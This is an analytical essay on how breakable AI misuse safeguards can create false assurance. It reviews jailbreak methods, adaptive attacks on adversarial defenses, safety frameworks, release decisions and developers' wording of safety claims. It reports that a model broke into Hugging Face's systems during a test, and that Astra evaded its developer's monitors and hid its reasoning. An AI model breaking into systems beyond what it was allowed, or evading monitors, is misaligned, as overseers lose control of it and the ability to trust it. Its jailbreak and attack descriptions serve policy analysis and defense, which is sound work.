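# False Assurance from Breakable AI Misuse Safeguards

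## What misuse safeguards are and how they could mislead

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the models' inputs and outputs, and ban accounts that look malicious. Outside testers keep finding ways past these measures, while the models keep getting more capable. This raises a worry about false assurance, which is having more confidence in a protection than the evidence supports. If a developer says its safeguards deal with the danger, and the public and regulators take its word, perhaps nobody will push for anything stronger.

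### What a model could help an attacker do

The worry mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and three kinds of attack: biological, chemical and cyber.

In biology, a model can supply know-how that used to take years of training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, covers models released up to October 2025. It describes an AISI study in which non-experts tried to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible protocol is still far from a weapon, but AISI also reports that novices given a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

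Researchers call this kind of gain uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. It is hard to measure, partly because testing it on real weapons tasks could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that Yoshua Bengio chaired with contributions from over 100 experts, describes one study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used models that quickly became outdated. Evaluators have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones.

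The cyber evidence is more direct because testers can try a model on real software. In 2025, AISI saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task for the first time. By September 2026, OpenAI had judged in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Given the right tools and access, it would not need a person to guide each step.

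### Safeguards in layers, and how people get past them

*Preventing AI Misuse*, Ben Clifford's survey from the GPT-4 period, covers most of the points at which developers can intervene. Before training, a developer can remove harmful material from the data. It can then train the model further on examples of refusing dangerous requests, and give it standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. It can also add classifiers, which are separate automated systems that scan requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. It can monitor accounts over time, and warn or ban users who keep triggering the classifiers. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For example, a model trained to refuse more will also refuse some harmless requests, and monitoring reduces users' privacy.

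The methods have improved since then, but the basic plan has not changed much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a combination of blocking safeguards and monitoring under the heading "defense in depth". Any one barrier may fail, so the developer sets up several. A second barrier adds little, however, if it fails on the same requests as the first.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Early jailbreaks were simple. Users switched to a language that the filters handled badly, or asked for the dangerous information as part of a script for a play. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and users jailbroke it within 24 hours. Current attacks on the best-defended models take far more skill, but AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is, roughly,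 one technique that works across many harmful requests.

Safeguards also differ widely between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the research group FAR.AI reported attacking four leading models under identical conditions. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to safeguard. A user who runs one on their own computer can switch off the filters and cheaply undo the refusal training, and the developer can't patch a copy it doesn't host.

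Some misuse needs no jailbreak, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024). A phishing email is an ordinary email, but it links to a malicious page that the model isn't given. To refuse all phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails. They therefore argued that much of the defense against misuse has to be outside the model, such as in email scanners. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted many of their points but argued that the model is sometimes the right place to intervene.

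### Safety frameworks and system cards

Two kinds of document connect these technical measures to a decision about release. The first is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which abilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they call for. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, lists features that recur across the frameworks, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities.

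OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is one example. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So the company that wants to sell the model also decides when the risk is small enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way, so the text may well change.

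The other document is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders can look there for the evidence behind an adequacy claim, a statement that the safeguards are sufficient for the risk the model poses, but they often have to take much on trust. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarizes the international report's findings of late 2025, notes that companies' framework commitments are difficult for outsiders to verify.

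### From a breakable safeguard to weaker pressure

Put as a chain, the worry has four links:

1. A developer deploys a dangerous capability behind a safeguard that attackers can break.
2. The developer claims that the safeguard is adequate.
3. The public, or regulators, come to believe that the risk is handled.
4. Pressure falls, whether for stronger measures or for withholding the capability.

Each link in the chain can fail separately and needs its own evidence, though people sometimes argue as if a jailbreak established them all. A specialist with a week to spare might break a safeguard that still holds against everyone who would want to misuse the model. The capability the safeguard blocks might give so little uplift that a break hardly matters. A developer might describe its safeguards honestly, including their limits; Clifford quotes Anthropic conceding that its systems were not "perfectly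 safe". The audience might never hear a developer's safety claim, or might not believe it. People who believe it might still want strict regulation, or might not have pressed for regulation even without the claim.

The chain describes a harm only if people also trust the safeguard more than the evidence warrants. If the safeguard is sufficient, a drop in pressure is reasonable.

Clifford thought the benefits of the models of the time probably outweighed their harms, largely because the models were not very capable. But a single misuse of a sufficiently dangerous model could be catastrophic, and Clifford suggested that developers should perhaps withhold such a model until safeguards became more reliable. People will consider withholding it for this reason only if they know how unreliable the safeguards are. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a reason why people might not want to know. They thought the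 belief that safety can be built into a model persists because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. Companies could tell whether a model was safe to release, and it would be clear who was accountable when a safety guarantee failed.

### An earlier "false sense of security"

Machine-learning researchers met a version of this problem years earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Much of the current suspicion of untested safeguards comes from that experience. Changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a classifier misidentify an object it had recognized correctly. Attackers usually find these changes using the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each pixel and so gives the direction in which to change it.

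By 2018 researchers had proposed several defenses that seemed to withstand such attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them disrupted the gradient, for example by adding randomness or a step with no usable slope, without fixing the model's weakness. Attacks that followed the gradient therefore failed, even though harmful inputs could still be found.

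The way round was often simple. Suppose a defense passes each image $x$ through a cleaning step $g$ before the classifier $f$ sees it, and suppose $g$ has no useful gradient. Cleaning is supposed to leave the picture nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can therefore run the image through $g$ as normal, and pretend that $g$ did nothing when calculating the gradient at a given image $\hat{x}$:

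$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Where a defense relied on randomness, the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. With these and one further technique, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that each paper had set for itself. Four of the results give an idea of the gap:

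| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The thermometer encoding result is the most troubling of these. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images, was one of the two approaches whose claims held up. Used alone, it kept 47% accuracy against distortions of the same size. Adding thermometer encoding, a different way of representing pixel values, raised the measured accuracy to 80% but lowered the real accuracy to 30%, so anyone choosing between the two by their published numbers would have picked the weaker protection.

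The researchers could overrate their defenses without being dishonest, because they had tested them with attacks that the defenses happened to disable. For random resizing, they had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues concluded that a defense needs testing against adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defense is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. They also concluded that a defense's inventors should make specific claims that others can check, such as its accuracy against a given size of distortion and a given kind of attacker. A promise that risks are "sufficiently minimized" is too vague to check in this way.

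Athalye and colleagues had listed some warning signs of a spoiled gradient, and other researchers began using the list as a sufficient test. Four years later, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) echoed the earlier paper's phrase in the title of *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which argued that the list missed cases. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 recent language model defenses with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported near-zero success for attackers.

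The parallel with commercial safeguards is imperfect. The attackers of 2018 could inspect the whole model and try as often as they liked. A member of the public attacking a hosted chatbot sees only its answers, and the company can close the account or fix the vulnerability. In both cases, though, a defense's success against the attacks its makers tried may be little evidence that it will stop the next one.

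### What a breakable safeguard still does

Defenders of imperfect safeguards can accept all of this and still think them well worth having, because most people who might misuse a model are not experts. AISI compared two models released six months apart and extracted answers to biological misuse requests from both. An expert needed ten minutes and an already public technique to break the earlier model's safeguards, but over seven hours and a newly invented attack to break the later model's. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Some attackers will therefore give up and others will be delayed, which gives society time to prepare.

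Attackers on a hosted model also leave a record. Narayanan and Kapoor have doubts about building safety into models, but they think identifying malicious users afterwards is a far easier technical problem. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account instead of judging each request alone, and the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor added that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how well this was working.

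Part of the disagreement is over whether a defense is more robust if it takes more effort to break. Athalye and colleagues held that it is not, even if one defense takes one second to break and another takes ten. That is a sensible rule for judging whether a defense works against the strongest attacker, but a poor guide to how many people will get through, since real attackers have limited skill and patience, and a fortyfold increase in effort could deter most of them. But where one success would be a catastrophe, as Clifford feared, the few attackers who don't give up matter most.

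## How a judgement that safeguards are adequate permits release

Companies' safety frameworks set out similar steps to a release. The developer tests what the model can do. If the model reaches a capability threshold, the developer builds safeguards, and people inside the company judge whether they are good enough. If they are, the company can release the model, even though it is just as capable as it was before it had safeguards. It therefore matters a good deal who makes this judgment and how much evidence they need.

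### OpenAI: from test to "sufficiently minimize"

The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI wrote it to address "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

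OpenAI first estimates what an attacker could get out of the model by testing a version that hardly ever refuses. It decides in advance which scores count as a warning, and experts can investigate further where the results are unclear. The company treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that recommends safeguards, uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

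Staff then compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimates the risk that remains with them in place. OpenAI allows staff to argue that users cannot extract the dangerous capability, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The evidence can include how much effort red-teamers needed to break the safeguards and how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak. A jailbreak doesn't automatically refute a finding that the safeguards are adequate, because that finding may have rested on monitoring or on vetting users.

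OpenAI undertakes to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its published framework doesn't specify how high any threshold will be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both descriptions seem fair, because OpenAI now asks for more kinds of evidence but hasn't committed to how strong that evidence must be.

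After reading the report, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions for release. It should keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership appoints the group's members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, and can accept residual risk and decide without the advisory group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

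OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. A model whose safeguards were judged inadequate could therefore, in principle, be approved later with the same safeguards.

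### Anthropic: risk weighed against benefit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, promises less than earlier versions, which committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the careless developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

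For models that could significantly help people with basic training produce known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard itself, though it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it recommends a stricter standard, under which even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the models reliably. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of such models and to help policymakers prepare, but does not say that it expects to meet the stricter standard.

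Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Each report must estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the decision.

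So Anthropic can release a model that it openly describes as posing significant absolute risk. Saying so may give readers a more accurate picture than a finding that the risk is "sufficiently minimized", but low risk is no longer a firm condition of release. When safeguards fall short, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing. It commits more firmly to a delay if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research. That delay would last until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead.

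The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed the general release of a model that had reached a "critical capability level" only after a governance body within the company found the case for its safety adequate.

### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a stronger set of protections than it had given any earlier model. Anthropic designed these protections to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. It had not established that the model needed them, and described using them as a precaution that would also let it test and refine them before they became necessary.

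The precaution also made the release permissible. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold and had the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not yet shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the thresholds. Without the safeguards, it would have had to show this, find some interim protection, or wait.

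Anthropic designed the safeguards for a narrow purpose, to stop the model from guiding someone through the long series of steps needed to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its Constitutional Classifiers, trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations, checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked the dangerous ones. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found jailbreaks, and planned to train new classifiers on variations of those jailbreaks.

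Anthropic's announcement openly described the limits of ASL-3. The safeguards did not aim to prevent jailbreaks that worked only on particular requests, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks. It reported that early tests suggested a substantial reduction in successful attacks, but left the details to a longer report. The protection was partial, and someone who heard only that Anthropic had activated its next safety level might have expected much more.

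### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a capable model. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone with safeguards, but a recall followed the same month.

Restricted access is also a safeguard, but unlike a classifier, it prevents most would-be attackers from sending the model a prompt at all. After a general release they can all try, and classifiers and monitoring have to stop those whom restricted access used to keep out. Much more then depends on whether the developer has judged those systems correctly. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 in July is some evidence that they were strong. The order of events does not show that better safeguards led to the wider release, because competition or customer demand could also have contributed.

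### Astra: from warning to release in 27 days

The steps are clearer in the case of OpenAI's Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity. In this situation, the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

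OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and it promised to extend the framework. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

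According to the September 1 post, the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. They also had to catch dangerous actions the model took on its own. The post included both this standard and the finding that Astra met it.

Some of the evidence was impressive. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and account monitoring might have stopped some of the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. But the test requests were OpenAI's own, and a round of red-teaming was still under way when the company announced its finding. By the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)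 reported that new automated attacks had validated the improvements, but also that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's monitors.

OpenAI limited access to the full capability. A small group of testers would get it first for advanced cybersecurity work, followed by defenders in a program named Daybreak Blue. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that this restriction also stops some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own systems.

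### Safeguards as a license to release

A skeptic could argue that safeguards serve as a license to release a model. A company might hesitate to offer the general public an unprotected model that finds unknown software flaws. Under its framework, it can release the model once it has built safeguards and judged them adequate. The people who make that judgement work for the company that wants to sell the model, and nobody has told them exactly how good the safeguards must be, so they could be lenient without being dishonest. Once they approve the model, many more people can use it, and some of the misuse gets through. There could then be more misuse in total than if nobody had invented the safeguards.

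A simple model shows when this would happen. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are made up. Let $q_0$ be the chance that the developer would release the model if it had no safeguards, and $q_1$ the chance that it releases the model with them. Let $p$ be the share of misuse that gets through the safeguards, and let $M$ be the misuse expected after an unprotected release. Expected misuse is then $q_0M$ without safeguards and $q_1pM$ with them. Safeguards reduce misuse only if

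$$q_1 p < q_0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < \frac{q_0}{q_1}.$$

Suppose the developer would have a 20% chance of releasing the model if it had no safeguards, and a 90% chance if it had them. The break-even value of $p$ is $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22. Because the safeguards make release 4.5 times as likely, they need to block about 78% of misuse to offset the higher chance of release.

| Share of misuse that gets through | Expected misuse with safeguards | Compared with 0.20*M* without them |
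|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09*M* | 55% lower |
| 0.22 | about 0.20*M* | about the same |
| 0.30 | 0.27*M* | 35% higher |

The answer depends heavily on $q_0$, which nobody can observe. If the developer had an 80% chance of releasing the model anyway, the break-even share rises to 0.89 and almost any safeguard reduces misuse. If the chance was only 2%, the safeguards must block nearly 98%. Two people who agree about how often jailbreaks succeed can still disagree about the license argument if one thinks companies would release dangerous models regardless.

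False assurance can increase expected misuse because the chance of release depends on how well the developer believes the safeguards work, while the amount of misuse depends on how well they actually work. If a developer thinks that 10% of misuse gets through but 30% does, it will believe it has cut expected misuse by more than half when it has raised it by a third. Mistakes of that size are quite possible, since the defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined performed far worse than first reported.

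Astra's 8.5% is a share of test requests, and an attacker can send more than one, so putting it into the formula as $p$ would not show that the safeguards pass easily. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one worked. But real attempts are not independent, the classifiers would stop some of them, and the company may close the account before the tenth. The true value of $p$ could be well above or well below 8.5%.

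The formula also leaves out the benefits of release, $B$, measured in the same units as the harm $M$. With the same chances of release and 30% of misuse getting through, safeguards improve the expected result once $B$ exceeds $0.1M$, even though they lead to more misuse. But a protected release does more good than harm only if $B$ exceeds $0.3M$. Between those values, a developer could truthfully say that its safeguards made things better, even though withholding the model would have been better still for the public.

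Releasing a model adds little misuse if attackers already have an equally capable one without safeguards. The formula also treats all misuse as one quantity, so a thousand small frauds could count the same as one attack that kills thousands of people. It also leaves out time, although a delay of even a few months might let defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

### Whether the condition ever blocks a release

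A natural reply is that these conditions burden OpenAI more than a license usually burdens its holder, and a company that wanted only an excuse to release could have found an easier one. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It estimated that its new monitoring during training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

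The safeguards against misuse were part of the reason for the delay, though it's hard to say how large a part. Most of the delay had another cause. An unreleased OpenAI model had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI spent much of the pause isolating research systems and watching for unauthorized actions by models, which does little to stop a customer with a jailbreak.

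OpenAI did hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A safety standard can therefore stop a release at a company with strong reasons to go ahead. The problem was again unauthorized behavior, which OpenAI had to balance against the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, so the delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model because people could jailbreak it.

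Such refusals would change the calculation a lot if they were common. Suppose a developer found its safeguards inadequate often enough to bring $q_1$ down from 0.9 to 0.6. The break-even share would rise from 0.22 to 0.33, and safeguards that let 30% of misuse through would reduce misuse instead of increasing it. Outsiders would need to know how often this happens, but OpenAI promises to publish its results and reasoning only for "major deployments", so a model that failed the review and was never released need not appear in the public record.

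## How developers word their claims about safeguards

Outsiders don't see the internal review that clears a model for release. They read about its result in a system card or blog post, where some claims commit the developer to much more than others. One successful attack is enough to disprove a promise that the safeguards will stop attacks of that kind, but a developer could truthfully call its safeguards the best it has ever built even if most attacks succeed. A hurried reader may take either claim to mean that the danger is under control.

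### Six kinds of claim

One way to sort developers' claims about safeguards is by what evidence would disprove them. The examples here come from three documents. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July with a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company was bringing Fable 5 back after withdrawing it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer version of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4.

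| Kind of claim | Source | Wording | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | OpenAI | "safeguards will still stop the model from allowing severe harm" | One case of severe harm that got past the safeguards |
| Comparative | OpenAI | "our most robust yet" | Earlier safeguards that hold up better against the same attacks |
| Measured | Anthropic | "blocked in over 99% of cases" | A repeat of the same test with a lower rate |
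| Search-based | Anthropic | "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" | Proof that a tester had already found one |
| Procedural | OpenAI | "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation" | Proof that the group never used the report |
| Scoped | Anthropic | "not expected to block all low-risk routine cyberdefense capabilities" | Proof that Anthropic did mean to block them all |

Comparative claims commit a developer to little, because they don't state how strong the earlier safeguards were. OpenAI called its safeguards as a whole "our most robust yet", and the new classifiers may well justify that claim. But the underlying model, Sol, had hardly improved. OpenAI found that Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 and handled severe biology requests safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5.

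OpenAI also wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. If both generations faced the same activity, the older safeguards blocked at most about a tenth of it. More likely, the new ones block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones, which would fit OpenAI's warning about friction for ordinary users. Either way, readers can't tell from this figure how much harmful activity still gets through.

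The strength of a claim that no one has found a way around a safeguard depends on who searched and for how long. Anthropic was wise to include the word "yet" in its claim, since the UK AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested.

Procedural claims describe what a company did, and they can be true even when the safeguard is useless. In an extreme example from 2024, Meta advertised "technical guardrails that limit how the model will respond to certain queries", as quoted in Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*. Meta had added guardrails to its Llama models, but it had also released the models' weights, so users could remove the guardrails in minutes. When Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama, Meta replied that such use was unauthorized, though it had no way to enforce this policy.

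Claims that state a safeguard's limits are often the most useful to a careful reader, though they can look like excuses. When Anthropic listed what its ASL-3 measures "do not aim to" prevent, it told people in advance which jailbreaks would count as failures. The danger is that a developer sets the limits after seeing the jailbreak.

### The GPT-5.6 system card

OpenAI opens the card by writing that the safeguards are "built to deliver these models safely and at scale" and that it has put them in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Both phrases describe OpenAI's purpose, which few people would doubt, but leave open whether the safeguards achieve it.

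The firmest sentence comes in a list of the six most important things to know. OpenAI explains that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and writes that "we've designed our safety stack so that", if an attacker completes one of them, the safeguards "will still stop the model from allowing severe harm". This describes a design, and designs can fail. If someone did cause severe harm with Sol, OpenAI could reply that it had described its design truthfully. Most readers will probably take the sentence as a prediction, which a single catastrophe would refute.

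The hedges appear much later, in the chapter on safeguards. OpenAI writes there that it is "likely that some such jailbreaks will exist for any model", referring to universal jailbreaks. It also reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing so far, often within hours, and it expects more testing to find similar ones. Some of the jailbreaks AISI found kept working through long, multi-step tasks such as finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit.

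None of this strictly contradicts the opening. Unlike real attackers, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they got live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI can also ban an account later, and someone who obtains an exploit still has to carry out an attack with it. So even someone with a universal jailbreak might be unable to cause severe harm. But readers have to assemble this argument from material dozens of pages apart, and it supports a weaker claim than "will still stop".

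The choice of verb also affects how much a developer claims. OpenAI says that before launch it had mitigated all the findings from four private organizations that also attacked the safeguards. It says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. This wording leaves open whether the fixes succeeded, and a fix for one jailbreak may not stop its variants.

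OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks earlier, has the same firm sentences in its opening. By July, OpenAI had added a point about taking "a more conservative approach" while it continued to strengthen the system against adaptive attacks. The addition hints at a problem, but readers could hardly guess from it that AISI had broken the safeguards in every round.

### Anthropic on the return of Fable 5

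Anthropic published its post about Fable 5 on June 30, when the US government lifted export controls on the model. The government had imposed them after learning that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it had suspended access for everyone.

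The "over 99%" figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, which Anthropic had trained a new classifier specifically to block. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem Amazon found, but weak evidence about the next technique, since the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke had also done well against the attacks their makers tried. Anthropic made the limit clear, but a reader who remembers the claim as "Fable 5 blocks 99% of jailbreaks" will think the model much safer than the evidence supports.

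Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, had tried the safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". An outside opinion is useful, but Anthropic didn't say which attacks the researchers tried or how many hours they spent, gave no comparison, and reported CAISI's judgement in its own words.

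Anthropic's boldest claim is that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other. Fable 5 lacks those abilities only in that its safeguards keep users from reaching them. Later in the post, Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5 "at the time of writing". The unqualified claim about Fable 5's capabilities therefore depends on a search for jailbreaks that was still going on.

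Anthropic also described a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as minor if it gets a user only into this band, and it put all the jailbreaks reported so far in this category. The margin makes technical sense because it gives the classifiers room for error. It also means that someone can bypass the classifiers without refuting Anthropic's claim, so outsiders need to know exactly where the margin ends. Anthropic illustrated it with a diagram and a few examples.

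Anthropic expects that "the vast majority of jailbreaks will not successfully unblock dangerous behaviors". This could be true and still not very reassuring, because a single universal jailbreak could do more damage than a hundred minor ones.

### What summaries and headlines keep

Few people are likely to read as far as the safeguards chapter of a system card. The short web notice for OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 Preview System Card* keeps the phrase "our most robust yet" but doesn't mention jailbreaks. The summary of the Fable 5 post in Anthropic's *Newsroom* gave the date of the model's return and mentioned a plan for scoring jailbreaks, but left out both the 99% figure and the admission that full robustness is probably impossible.

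OpenAI again separated the claim from the hedge when it released Astra in September. The safeguards chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. It also reports that OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and that the company then added mitigations. OpenAI's public safety overview repeats the card's opening almost word for word, so its readers learned that Astra was "significantly more robust than its predecessors" but not that universal jailbreaks probably exist.

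OpenAI did mention in the overview that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors, and journalists reported this. The full headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) continues "and admits it is better at hiding". The headline of Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* is more reassuring, and "in check" is a stronger claim than "sufficiently minimize", but the line underneath warns that the model can hide its reasoning.

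Reporters can also start from an outside tester's findings. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covered AISI's work on an earlier OpenAI model and headed its passage on safeguards "A universal jailbreak bypassed every safeguard". A handful of articles can't show what the press usually does, but a hedge seems more likely to reach the public if the developer puts it in the summary.

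### What a 4.4% success rate means for a persistent attacker

A single rate can mislead when attackers are free to try again, even though measured claims seem the most exact. Anthropic reported that, in a test with synthetic attacks, its first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also described this as having "blocked 95% of attacks" that might otherwise have got past the model's own training. The 95% is correct, since 4.4 is about 5% of 86, but like Astra's 8.5%, it is a share of attempts rather than of attackers.

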